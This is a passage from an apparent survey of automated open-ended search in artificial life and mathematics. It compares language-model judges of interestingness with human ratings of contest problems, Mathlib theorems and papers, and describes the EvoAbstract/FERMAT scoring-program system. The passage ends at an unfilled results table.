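Later systems have added other judgments to the distances. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-3, a small Google model, watch a Lenia world and propose the next target. They ran eight rounds from each of nine starting prompts. When each new target replaced the last, the novelty score within a world, measured by the nearest-neighbour distance above, rose by 0.009 (± 0.004), to an average of about 0.05 across all rounds. When each world had to match every target so far, they detected no gain. In one of those runs, starting from "a flower", Gemma-3 proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds.

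The targets also drifted toward biology. After "a pepperoni pizza", Gemma-3 suggested "pulsating bioluminescence". Baid and colleagues suspect that its training data caused the drift, but their prompt may have contributed just as much, because it described an artificial life simulation and asked for "interesting lifelike behaviour".

Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) brought back hand-chosen axes in *Evolving Many Worlds*. They evolve 30 worlds at a time, and in each world several neural networks compete for territory. Half of a world's score comes from ecological measures they chose, such as each competitor's average share of the grid and how much that share varies. The other half is the world's distance from the rest of the population, as measured by DINOv2. They warn that DINOv2 may introduce "anthropocentric, natural-image biases" into what counts as novel.

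The closest comparison with human explorers comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from about 2008 to 2016. Visitors picked the pictures they liked from a small set, the program produced mutated offspring, and others could continue from any published result. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the site with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of the visitors. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and in some runs Gemini received a random personality for each session. Higher scores in the table are better.

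| Who chose the pictures | Match to everyday objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Gemini | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

When Gemini ran without personalities, its pictures were barely more varied than random ones. It kept returning to the same pictures and published dozens of near-copies of them. People also made bigger leaps between subjects. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, whereas Gemini reached a similar car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

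With 1,000 personalities, the captions' variety score slightly exceeded the human score. But in the runs with many personalities, 10% to 20% of the pictures were noisy, unreadable patterns. Earle and colleagues suspect that these act like adversarial images, which lead a model to detect things that aren't there. The score measures how widely the captions spread out in an embedding space, so a model can raise it by describing noise in many different ways.

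ASAL's illumination faces a similar risk because it only increases distances between embeddings. Lenia and Boids can produce only certain kinds of image, which reduces the risk somewhat. Kumar and colleagues left neural cellular automata, their most flexible simulations, out of the open-ended search because they suspected the results would have no meaningful structure.

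## Contest mathematics: do models and people find the same problems interesting?

ASAL's image models can measure how different two pictures look, but a dull equation and a fascinating one may look similar. A search for interesting mathematics needs a judge that can follow the content. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra and colleagues tested language models for this role by comparing the models' ratings of contest problems with people's ratings. Contest problems are written for competitions, usually for school students, and each has a definite answer or proof.

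### The raters and the problems

Mishra and colleagues recruited 63 people online, all with some college mathematics. Each person rated ten problems for interest and difficulty on scales from 0 to 100, after thinking about each for at least a minute. People could define "interesting" however they liked. The invitation asked them to take part only if they found mathematics problems interesting, so the ratings reflect the tastes of people who already enjoy them.

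The study used only 18 problems. Eight were originals, mostly from American school competitions, and eight were variants that the researchers wrote by hand. One original asks for the value of 9901 × 101 − 99 × 10101, and its variant asks for 999001 × 1001 − 999 × 1001001. The answer to both is 2, which may be a pleasant surprise, but the variant takes more arithmetic. Other variants removed a step or made the wording ambiguous. The last two problems were controls, one of which was 28 + 13.

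Twelve language models from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba rated the same problems under nearly the same instructions. Each model answered repeatedly, so the researchers could compare the spread of its ratings with the spread among people.

### Agreement on averages

The first comparison used R², the square of the correlation between the people's average rating of each problem and a model's. R² is 1 if a straight line predicts the people's averages perfectly from the model's, and 0 if a straight line through the model's averages doesn't help predict them. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across the models. When the researchers repeatedly split the people into two random halves, the R² between the halves was about 0.7.

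The best model therefore seems to match people better than people match one another, but the comparison favors the models because each half of the raters gives noisier averages than the full group. After the standard Spearman–Brown correction, a judge who knew people's average tastes perfectly could reach an R² of about 0.9. The split-half figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.87.

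The choice of problems probably raised the models' scores too. Almost anyone can see that 28 + 13 is dull, and one extreme case can raise R² a lot. If a judge's ratings of the other 17 problems were unrelated to people's, but the judge and the people both placed 28 + 13 four standard deviations below the rest, R² would still be 0.22. That isn't enough to explain scores of 0.48 to 0.78, so the models can predict fairly well what people like on average. The set is too small and too varied in difficulty to show how well they would choose among problems that are all reasonably good.

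### Agreement on how much people differ

R² compares only average ratings and ignores differences in scale. A model that rated every problem between 70 and 75 could still score a perfect 1 if the order and relative spacing were right. To compare whole sets of ratings, Mishra and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that ratings must move along the scale to turn one set into the other. Suppose four people rate a problem 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model rates it 50 every time. The averages are identical, but the model's ratings would have to move by 30, 10, 10 and 30 points to match, so the distance is 20.

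The two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart on this measure. The closest model, Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points from the people, and GPT-5 was 21.2 points away, slightly farther than the model in the example.

Mistral 7B did best, even though it was one of the smallest and weakest models in the study. Its advantage probably came from randomness, since its distance from people rose to 19.0 when a lower temperature made its answers less random. Random answers can match how much people disagree without containing any information about who disagrees or why.

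Pooling several models' ratings worked better, reducing the distance to 9.07, slightly less than the distance between the two human halves. Some models probably give higher ratings overall than others, so the pooled ratings cover a wider range than any one model's. A search could use the pooled ratings to avoid discarding problems that some people love and others find dull. This would first require checking that the models' ratings differ on the same problems as people's ratings do, since combining models that rate high with models that rate low would produce differing ratings on every problem.

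Single model judges also have trouble with the spread of ratings in other subjects. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models and more than 450 people how much fun 121 board games would be. Most of the games were new variants of tic-tac-toe, and people rated them before playing. For some games, the human ratings had two peaks because one group expected to enjoy the game and another didn't, and most models missed this. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that models judging research ideas also bunch their ratings, around the upper middle of the scale.

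### Interesting or merely difficult?

For a search, the biggest problem is that the models' ratings of interest closely tracked their ratings of difficulty. The R² between the two ratings was 0.9 or higher for the four models that the study labels as reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The human mean was 0.47. Some of this large gap may be noise, since people rate less consistently than models do.

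The table also gives the Wasserstein distance between each model's difficulty ratings and people's. The ratings from two halves of the human group were 9.2 points apart.

| Model | R² between interest and difficulty | Distance from people's difficulty ratings |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 23.7 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.93 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 235B Thinking | 0.90 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 29.1 |
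| Llama 4 Scout | 0.62 | 18.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 16.0 |

The other five models scored between 0.86 and 0.89 in the first column, so the confusion isn't limited to reasoning models.

In a system like OMNI, a judge that rates interestingness mostly by difficulty adds little to what the agent's success rate already provides. A search guided by such a judge could also keep raising the score of a problem like 9901 × 101 − 99 × 10101 by lengthening the numbers, which would make the problem harder but no more surprising.

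Difficulty is still somewhat useful as a guide. In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write programming-contest problems and asked top competitors to grade them. The correlation between a problem's difficulty and the experts' ratings of its quality was as high as 0.60. But *Leveling up fun*, which analysed about 1.8 million player votes on levels of three video games, found that players preferred intermediate difficulty. A judge that always favours the harder option would agree with these players when comparing easy levels, but not when comparing hard ones. Since Mishra and colleagues' crowd rated mostly school-competition problems and easier variants, their data may understate how much such a judge would err on harder problems.

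A judge of this kind also needs to estimate what people find difficult, which models often do poorly. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models' estimates of the difficulty of exam questions with data on real students. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.28. The models' estimates clustered toward the easy end and matched one another more closely than they matched the student data. Prompting a model to take the role of a weak student gave inconsistent results. Pooling also had limits here, because adding weaker models made the combined estimates worse.

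Stronger models have since replaced all of these, but greater ability may not fix the problem. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 solved problems better than the older GPT-4.1 but ranked their difficulty less accurately (0.34, against 0.44). When Collins and colleagues asked who would probably win each board game, GPT-5's answers were closer than o3's to the results of perfect play but further from what people expected. A model that solves a problem easily may be less able to tell where a person would get stuck.

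### The reasons people give

For the second part of their study, Mishra and colleagues surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Each competitor rated four problems from past Olympiad shortlists, with the option of reading the solutions first, and then ticked reasons for their ratings from a list. Most problems got only one or two ratings, too few to compare people and models problem by problem, so the researchers compared their reasons instead.

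The competitors' three most common reasons were that the statement was simple and elegant, that the solution needed no sophisticated techniques, and that the solution was elegant. The reasons the models chose correlated only weakly with the competitors' reasons. This makes the good agreement on averages less reassuring, because a judge that ranks problems correctly for the wrong reasons may fail when the problems change. For example, a problem can be hard because it needs a clever idea or because it needs advanced theory. The competitors' second reason suggests that they value the first kind, but a rating based on difficulty alone would not separate the two.

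The reasons people tick on a list don't fully explain why they like a problem, and some of contestants' reasons are specific to competitions. A problem that needs little theory is fair in a competition and fun to attempt, but a research mathematician may value a theorem because it connects two advanced theories.

### When a model writes the problems

People wrote all the problems discussed so far, but the judge in a system such as OMNI-EPIC almost always evaluates things that another model has just invented. Mishra and colleagues also tested model-written problems. They had Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3 write 30 problems each, then removed 12 that had no valid answer, all of them by Mistral. Thirty new raters scored 24 of the remaining problems, with 15 raters per problem, without knowing where the problems came from.

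People liked many of the model-written problems. In the favourite, by Qwen, the task is to count the four-digit numbers whose digits in odd positions have the same sum as those in even positions. It got an average of 82.6 out of 100. A problem by Mistral came second in its batch with 75.3. It defines d and i by two pairs of equations, and the task is to find the remainder when d is divided by i. As printed in the study, the equations give d = 11.4 and i = 3, so the question hardly makes sense. People can evidently find a flawed problem interesting, so a search needs a separate check for validity.

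The judges did much worse on the model-written problems. The best judge's correlation with human judgments was 0.336 (an R² of 0.11), which wasn't statistically significant. With 24 problems, a correlation has to be above about 0.4 to be significant, and the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.65. The result therefore gives no good evidence that the judges could predict what people would find interesting, though it doesn't rule that out. The models that agreed best with people on human-written problems were not reliably the best on model-written ones, so a developer who picked a judge by testing it on old contest problems could easily pick the wrong one.

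Zhou and colleagues found an even weaker match on their programming problems, where o3's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty. The experts agreed well with one another about quality (0.71), so there were real differences for o3 to detect. GPT-4o and o3 agreed just as well with each other (0.72), so a second model's approval would have added little evidence that people would like a problem. A model's difficulty ratings predicted the experts' quality scores better than its quality ratings did, although the correlation was still only about 0.18.

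One likely reason agreement would drop when a model writes the problems is that the easy cases disappear. A capable generator rarely produces anything as dull as 28 + 13, so the judge has to make finer distinctions. The generator may also have learned much the same idea of a good problem as the judge, so its problems would have the features the judge rates highly whether or not people enjoy them. In a long search, Goodhart's law would make this worse.

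A judge can still be useful in a loop if its question is narrower. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to prove about 3,300 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. For each statement that the model can't yet prove, a second copy writes an easier practice problem. A third copy, the Guide, judges whether the practice problem is relevant to the target and cleanly stated. The program rewards the problem writer as follows, where s is the share of attempts that solve the practice problem:

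reward = (1 − s) × Guide's score

The first factor is zero if no attempt solves the problem or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. For example, if two of eight attempts succeed, the first factor is 0.75, and a Guide score of 0.2 for a messy statement reduces the reward to 0.15.

Without the Guide, the writer's reward depended on difficulty alone, and its problems became long and convoluted. More than 80% of them ended in alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original statements. The solver got more problems it could learn from but progressed more slowly on the targets. The projected final success rate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a small difference but slightly larger than the uncertainty Bailey and colleagues estimate for such projections.

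The Guide doesn't have to predict what anyone would enjoy, and its preference for simple statements fits the reasons Olympiad competitors gave most often. That preference came from the researchers, who read the invented problems during a long trial run, looked for flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to mark those flaws down.

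## Theorems that mathematicians single out: a judge against computable features

The contest ratings came from people who answered researchers' questions about a few dozen problems. Mathematicians also leave a much larger record of their taste unprompted, by choosing which theorems to state in an introduction, put on a list or give a name. *What makes a theorem interesting?*, by Silvère Gangloff of the University of Ostrava, uses this record to test a language-model judge against a simpler method, a weighted sum of 15 numbers that a program computes from each theorem and its proof.

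### Three records of taste

Most of the data come from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, the proof-checking language that Bailey and colleagues also used. A program can extract which earlier results each proof in the library uses. Gangloff took the 237,115 theorems that people had written by hand and recorded three ways in which mathematicians single some of them out:

- Main results: contributors often begin a file with a list of its main results. These lists contain 3,205 of the theorems.
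- Curated lists: four lists kept alongside the library link to important theorems. They include Wiedijk's "100 theorems", a list of famous results that people use to compare proof-checking systems, and the topics of a standard undergraduate course.
- Named theorems: a comment in the library calls the theorem by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". There are 1,684 of these.

The labels barely overlap. For any two of them, at most 10% of the theorems with either label have both.

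Gangloff assumes that the more interesting a group finds a theorem, the more likely the group is to single it out. This can fail because a name usually goes to whoever proved a theorem first, even if someone later finds a better version. A course may include a theorem because it is easy to teach, and a fine lemma in a little-read paper may never get any attention. But these distortions affect different labels, so a pattern that appears in all three probably has another cause. The labels also come almost entirely from pure mathematics, so they miss other purposes, such as an engineer's need for a formula to compute something.

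### Fifteen numbers instead of a judge

Programs that invent mathematics have used formulas for interestingness since the 1970s, but any single formula has counterexamples. A long proof of a short statement often marks a deep theorem, yet a routine computation can have the same shape, and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines. Gangloff therefore combines 15 features, all of them available as soon as someone has proved the theorem. They include:

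- The length of the proof divided by the length of the statement. A statement of 50 symbols with a proof of 5,000 gets 100.
- The depth of dependencies, which is the length of the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem. If the proof uses a lemma, which uses another lemma, which uses a definition, the depth is 3.
- The spread of subfields among the results that the theorem uses, measured by the entropy −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share that comes from subfield k. If half of them come from algebra and a quarter each from topology and number theory, the entropy is 1.5. If they all come from algebra, it is 0.

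Six more features measure things like the size of the statement and the number of hypotheses. The other six need language models. Four measure how surprising the statement is to a model, and two use embeddings to measure how much the theorem differs from other results.

The program replaces each number with its percentile among theorems of the same subfield, so a field with long proofs gets no advantage. It then computes

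score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₁₅φ₁₅

where each φ is a percentile and each w is the weight of that feature. Suppose there were only two features, depth with a weight of 0.5 and the number of arguments left for Lean to infer with a weight of −0.2. A theorem at the 90th percentile for depth and the 30th for inferred arguments would score 0.45 − 0.06 = 0.39. The weights come from logistic regression, a standard method that chooses them so that the score predicts a label as well as possible. Gangloff then tests the score on files that played no part in the fitting.

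The measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a theorem with the label scores higher than one without it. Suppose a subfield has two main results, with scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and three ordinary theorems, with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Pairing each main result with each ordinary theorem gives six pairs. The main result scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

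### Features and judge side by side

The main judge is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. It reads a theorem with its name hidden and rates it with a digit from 0, for a routine lemma, to 9, for a famous landmark. The final rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so equal probabilities for 3 and 6 give 4.5. The prompt includes the question "how significant or central would working mathematicians consider it?", so the judge probably draws on a model of human judgment.

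| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Depth of dependencies | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, given the statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

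The features scored higher than the judge on all three labels, but only the features used the proof. When Gangloff gave the judge the proof as well, on about 24,000 theorems, it scored 0.761, 0.820 and 0.794, while the features scored 0.748, 0.775 and 0.812 on the same theorems. The differences for main results and named theorems could be due to chance, but the judge's lead on curated lists is too large for that. Combining the two still beat the judge alone on every label, so the features contain information that the judge misses.

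Gangloff attributes the judge's lead to its knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. Gangloff rejects the simpler explanation that the model recognizes famous statements, because the lead was about the same on every list, including the undergraduate one, and because the judge had no such lead on named theorems, which are well known almost by definition. This argument isn't decisive, since undergraduate theorems appear in countless textbooks and should be easy to recognize too. Either way, the advantage comes from what people have written about the theorem, which can't be measured from the theorem itself.

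Even with an AUROC of about 0.8, a search program that kept only the highest-scoring theorems would probably keep mostly theorems that nobody had marked as main results. On average, 22% of the other theorems in a subfield score higher than a given main result, and Mathlib has more than 70 other theorems for each main result.

Gangloff tested two judges, both open models from 2024, and the ratings of the second, Llama-3.1-70B, closely matched those of the first. The tie between judge and features may therefore not hold for current models. In *ProofJudge*, Caldwell (2026) tested six newer models on a related question, using 218 pairs of versions of contributions to Mathlib. In each pair, reviewers had sent back one version and accepted a later one. The judges could search the library and scored each version without seeing the other. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the accepted version the higher score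 in 80.8% of pairs, and the weakest of the six did so in 63.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 had helped choose the pairs, which may have favoured it, and rerunning a judge changed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. The test also concerns how well a formal proof is written rather than how interesting the theorem is. But it shows that results can depend heavily on the choice of judge, and that a judge can use the library itself as evidence.

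### Use and difficulty are poor guides

Counts of how often later proofs use a theorem were a poor measure of its importance, and adding them to the 15 features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that such counts depend on how the Lean software works as well as on what mathematicians need. Lean inserts about three quarters of all the links between results automatically. The second most used item in the library, with 69,580 uses, is the trivial rule that everything equals itself, and the Chinese Remainder Theorem isn't in the top 100. A search couldn't use these counts anyway, because it has to decide which theorems to keep before anyone has used them.

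Difficulty, which dominated the models' ratings of contest problems, was also a weak guide to which theorems people single out. An automated prover with 32 attempts per theorem solved 8.2% of the singled-out theorems and 38.1% of random ones, so the singled-out theorems are clearly harder. But most of that difference disappears when they are compared with other theorems from the same file or subfield with statements of similar size, of which the prover solved 17.5%. Difficulty alone reached an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56.

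### One taste with small variations

People who document files, compile lists and name theorems might all value different things. To find out, Gangloff fitted one set of shared weights for the three groups, plus a deviation for each group that the method keeps small unless the data require it. The share of a group's taste that the shared weights capture is

(AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − 0.5)

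For main results, this ratio is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems.

These shares are somewhat inflated, because each group's own choices helped to set the shared weights. In a stricter test, which fits the weights on one group and applies them to another, weights from named theorems alone reach 0.706 on main results, or about 73% by the same formula. The groups still have a lot in common, but a search that learned only from named theorems would miss a good part of what the people who document files care about.

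Under the shared weights, theorems score higher if they have a long proof relative to the statement, a deep chain of earlier results, ingredients from several subfields and explicitly stated hypotheses. They score lower if the statement is improbable under a general language model. Only the signs of the weights are reliable, because some features are correlated. The groups differ mainly in emphasis. Depth carries the most weight for curated lists, while named theorems tend to have longer statements that are more probable under a language model. The emphasis on depth may partly reflect the purpose of the lists, since anyone compiling landmark theorems has to include deep ones.

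Subfields showed no detectable tastes of their own. Weights fitted separately for algebra, topology and so on predicted slightly worse than weights fitted on everything, and the same was true of about 30 categories of informal papers. Algebraists might still prize classifications and probabilists sharp estimates, but no feature records whether a theorem is either, so the comparison could not detect such preferences. Converting the feature values to percentiles also removes any difference between subfields in the typical length of proofs. The finding is best read as saying that subfields agree about the measured features of a good theorem, and it leaves open whether they agree about the content.

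Individual authors have tastes of their own. Gangloff looked at which results 500 prolific authors stated in their introductions, and estimated each author's deviation from the common weights separately for each half of their papers. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.01 for halves by different authors and 0.04 to 0.05 for random papers from the same category. The differences are stable but small, and accounting for them improved the predictions by only 0.008. People disagreed a good deal more about the contest problems, perhaps partly because raters of a contest problem can go by whatever they enjoy, whereas an author deciding what to put in an introduction is also thinking of readers.

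### Does agreement make a taste objective?

People with the same education might single out the same theorems because of the theorems themselves or because of that education. Gangloff therefore tested the shared weights on two other formal libraries, Metamath's and HOL Light's, which other communities built using different logics. Only five of the features exist in both of these libraries and in Mathlib, and none of them needs a language model. The table uses these five features to compare weights from Mathlib with weights fitted on each library's own labels.

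| Library and label | Mathlib's weights | Own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath, "100 theorems" | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Metamath, named after a person | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| Metamath, other names | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| HOL Light, "100 theorems" | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light, named after a person | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| HOL Light, other names | 0.536 | 0.741 |

The weights transfer well for famous theorems in Metamath and for theorems named after a person in both libraries, but badly for theorems with other kinds of names. In Metamath, most of these other names belong to elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which Mathlib's weights rank below the average result. People presumably name such laws because they need them constantly, and a search guided by the shared weights would tend to discard them.

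The successful transfers mostly show that the same famous theorems keep a similar shape when different people formalize them. They don't show that separate communities independently chose the same theorems, because the "100 theorems" list is the same in every library and names like Sylow's theorems come from a common history.

In *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023) compared two communities more directly by asking 24 British and 24 Chinese mathematicians to pick the more beautiful equation in each of a series of pairs. The two groups' scores for 20 equations correlated at 0.846, and both groups ranked Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, first. Sa and colleagues note that this agreement doesn't prove that beauty is objective, but gives no reason to reject the idea. Reputation can also shape these judgments. In an earlier experiment they review,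 pure mathematicians rated a proof more highly when they learned that it came from a celebrated collection of beautiful proofs.

The opposite view is that some theorems would stand out to any mathematician, human or not. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) treats all possible statements and proofs as an enormous network and argues that certain points in it are special independently of people. For example, a theorem is efficient if quoting its short statement saves going through a complicated proof. The ratio of proof length to statement length is closely related to this idea and had a positive weight in all three libraries, which is compatible with the objective view. But the ratio alone ranked Mathlib's theorems only moderately well, and every group that chose the theorems was human. Gangloff concludes that one can measure how far agreement extends but cannot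 establish objectivity itself.

### Ordinary papers

Formal libraries record every step of a proof, but most mathematics appears in papers that omit many steps. Gangloff extracted 384,000 theorems, lemmas and similar results from 20,144 papers of 2010 to 2018, and tried to predict which ones appeared in their paper's introduction. The judge reached an AUROC of 0.669, compared with 0.626 for features of the proof and 0.529, barely better than chance, for features of the statement. The features that had worked best in Mathlib require knowing what a proof depends on, which informal proofs mostly leave out. Prediction is also harder here because theorems from the introduction are compared with other results in the same paper, which the authors had already thought worth stating.

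A judge might pick out the headline theorems because the papers were in its training data. To check, Gangloff repeated the test on 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the release of all the language models involved. The judge scored slightly better on these than on the old papers (0.702, against 0.674), and so did the features (0.590, against 0.526), probably because the files for the older papers were often incomplete. So the judge's performance doesn't depend on having been trained on the paper it is judging, though it may still depend on having learned from thousands of others how mathematicians phrase a result they are proud of.

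Neither the judge nor the features were very good at predicting which of a paper's numbered results later papers would cite. Within 4,244 papers, the two together reached 0.601. Two simple facts, whether the authors stated a result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma, reached 0.625.

### Near-copies and new definitions

A search program produces many slight variations on each theorem, and these are hard to rank. For example, one theorem says that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. A specialization says that there is a prime larger than 1,000, and a weakening says that for every n there is a prime at least as large as n. Both are true, but neither is worth stating once the original is available. Gangloff had a language model write such variants for 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, kept those that an automated prover could prove, and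 tested whether the score ranked the original first.

With trivial variants removed, the features put the real theorem first in 62% of groups, compared with 45% for the judge and 26% for random choice. But nearly all of this success came from one feature, which measured how surprising the statement was given the preceding text in its file. The person who wrote that text already knew which theorem was coming, so the feature contained the answer. When Gangloff dropped that feature and included all the variants, the features succeeded in 33% of groups, about the same as the judge's 34%, with 21% expected by chance.

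Even this small advantage didn't carry over to new kinds of variant. Weights fitted without any specializations scored the specialization above the real theorem in 84% of pairs, because they reflected how the language model builds the other variants. The judge's result also calls for some caution, since Qwen2.5-32B both wrote and judged the variants. The failure matters because telling a theorem from its near-copies is much like telling a new task from "collect 8 coal", as OMNI's judge had to do.

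New definitions are harder to predict than theorems. For the 2,735 main definitions listed in Mathlib's files, the features reached an AUROC of only 0.609 and the judge 0.549. Later use was the best predictor, at 0.677, although it had added nothing for theorems. The definition of a prime number, for example, takes one line and contains nothing impressive. Its value lies in the theorems it makes possible, most of which nobody has proved when someone first writes it down. Gangloff also tried to predict which definitions that existed in July 2024 would be used most by 2026, but the features added nothing once earlier use was known.

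A search could therefore judge a theorem when it finds the proof, but it would have to keep a new definition provisionally and see what it leads to. This seriously limits open-ended search in mathematics, where new concepts open up new areas.

### How much the score needs to know about people

None of the 15 numbers measures what people believe, want or feel. Depth of dependencies alone, which can be computed without a language model, ranks a named theorem above an ordinary one 71% of the time. A program using such a score would reflect a good deal of human taste while containing hardly any model of humans, and its designers could read every weight.

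People still influence the score in other ways. Their choices set the weights, including whether a deep proof counts for or against a theorem. Six of the features use language models, whose estimates of what is surprising come largely from human text. The theorems are also a human selection, since somebody thought each one worth writing in Lean. A program that generates its own statements would have to reject far worse material, and the features failed the test closest to that situation, the one with variants.

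Nobody has yet run a search against these weights, and Goodhart's law would apply to them as much as to a judge. A long calculation with a short answer, like the contest problem with larger numbers, would score well on the ratio of proof length to statement length. A readable score at least makes it easier to see which feature the search is exploiting.

Readable criteria may also miss part of what mathematicians like. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict choices people had made in practice, such as which answer to accept on a mathematics question site. The first used only programs, the second added plain-language criteria scored by a language model, and the third trained a model directly on the texts and choices. In mathematics, the trained model predicted choices better than the programs and criteria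 combined, by 8% to 26% of its advantage over chance. With chance at 0.50, for example, scores of 0.70 for the trained model and 0.66 for the programs and criteria would give a gap of 0.04 out of 0.20, or 20%.

Programs that checked correctness hardly predicted which answers people accepted (0.55 at best), while worded criteria, such as whether every inference has a justification, reached about 0.65. These preferences concern answers and contributions rather than which theorems matter, but they fit the results for ordinary papers, where computable features also did poorly. Better features than a person would think of may capture some of what those features missed. Gangloff chose all 15 features by hand, whereas *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the measure of interestingness as a program.

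## EvoAbstract: a language model writes the measure of interestingness as a program

In most of the systems so far, a language model reads each task, story or theorem and judges it. In EvoAbstract, built by Tsoukalas and colleagues, the language model instead writes short Python programs that score mathematical concepts, and it never reads the mathematics that the search produces. A second system, FERMAT, tests each program by using it to guide a search, and the programs that lead to the best theories serve as examples for the next ones. The finished program runs without the language model.

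In earlier systems that invent mathematics, people usually wrote the scoring rules. AM, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s, had 242 hand-written rules, and 43 of them assessed how interesting a concept was. Colton, Bundy and Walsh give examples in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*: a concept is more interesting if AM has derived it in more than one way, and dull if several attempts have produced few examples. Colton's program, HR, added up measures such as novelty and simplicity, with weights that the user set. AM's successor, EURISKO, is a partial exception because it could write new rules itself. But Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that mechanical changes to a rule's code almost always made the rule useless until he designed a special language for writing rules.

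### How FERMAT builds a theory

FERMAT stores a theory as a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems, each linked to the ones it came from. Definitions also come with examples, such as (2, 4) for "x divides y", and non-examples, such as (2, 3). Following HR, FERMAT has nine rules for making new definitions from old ones and four for making conjectures. In number theory, an automated prover called Z3 has two seconds to prove or refute each conjecture.

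The rules are simple, but a chain of them can go a long way. This is one route from counting to the prime numbers:

| Rule | Applied to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | adding one | addition |
| Repeat, starting from zero | addition | multiplication |
| "There exists" | multiplication | x divides y |
| Count | x divides y | the number of divisors of y |
| Fix the output at 2 | the number of divisors of y | y is prime |

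At every step, the same rules also allow a huge number of pointless definitions, such as the numbers that are not the square of 5. The scoring program has to steer the search past them, and it does so at two points:

1. It scores every definition in the theory, and FERMAT draws a few to build on, favouring high scores.
2. FERMAT lists the ways to apply its rules to those definitions and works out what a random sample of them would produce.
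3. The scoring program scores each of these products, and FERMAT draws one to add to the theory, again favouring high scores.

A trial earns one point each time it produces a new item from a list that the researchers prepared in advance. For number theory, the list has 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory textbook, along with a few famous conjectures such as Goldbach's. Some ideas appear in more than one version so that the search gets credit whichever version it finds. For example, an even number can be defined as one that is divisible by 2 or as one that is double another number. A score of 20 may therefore represent fewer than 20 different ideas.

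### One program through a cycle

EvoAbstract keeps four separate populations of scoring programs, called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over all of them. Suppose one island contains two programs, one that gives high scores to definitions with many links to the rest of the theory and one that gives high scores to definitions with many examples and few non-examples. Their trials earn an average of 6 and 7 points, respectively.

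EvoAbstract shows both programs to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and asks for a better version. The prompt also lists 17 functions that look up facts about a concept or the theory, such as how many steps it took to build the concept. GPT-4o-mini might write a program that adds the two old scores, with more weight on the links. FERMAT then uses the new program to guide 16 trials. A program whose trials average 9 points is likely to serve as a parent in later rounds, while one whose trials average 3 probably won't.

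After every eighth round, GPT-4o-mini reads some of the high-scoring programs and turns useful pieces of them into named functions. The lines that compare examples with non-examples, for instance, could become a function called "example balance", which later programs on the island can use. Tsoukalas and colleagues call this step abstraction, and it is their main addition to FunSearch, an earlier method for evolving programs with a language model. A full run has 64 rounds and takes about 18 hours on 64 processors.

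### Results against hand-written measures

The researchers tried three starting points. The first had only zero, adding one, and equality. The second had basic arithmetic, including multiplication and divisibility. The third was a finite field with 27 elements, a small number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. This third starting point had its own list of 67 items. The table shows the average number of listed items found per trial.

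| Scoring program | Counting | Arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
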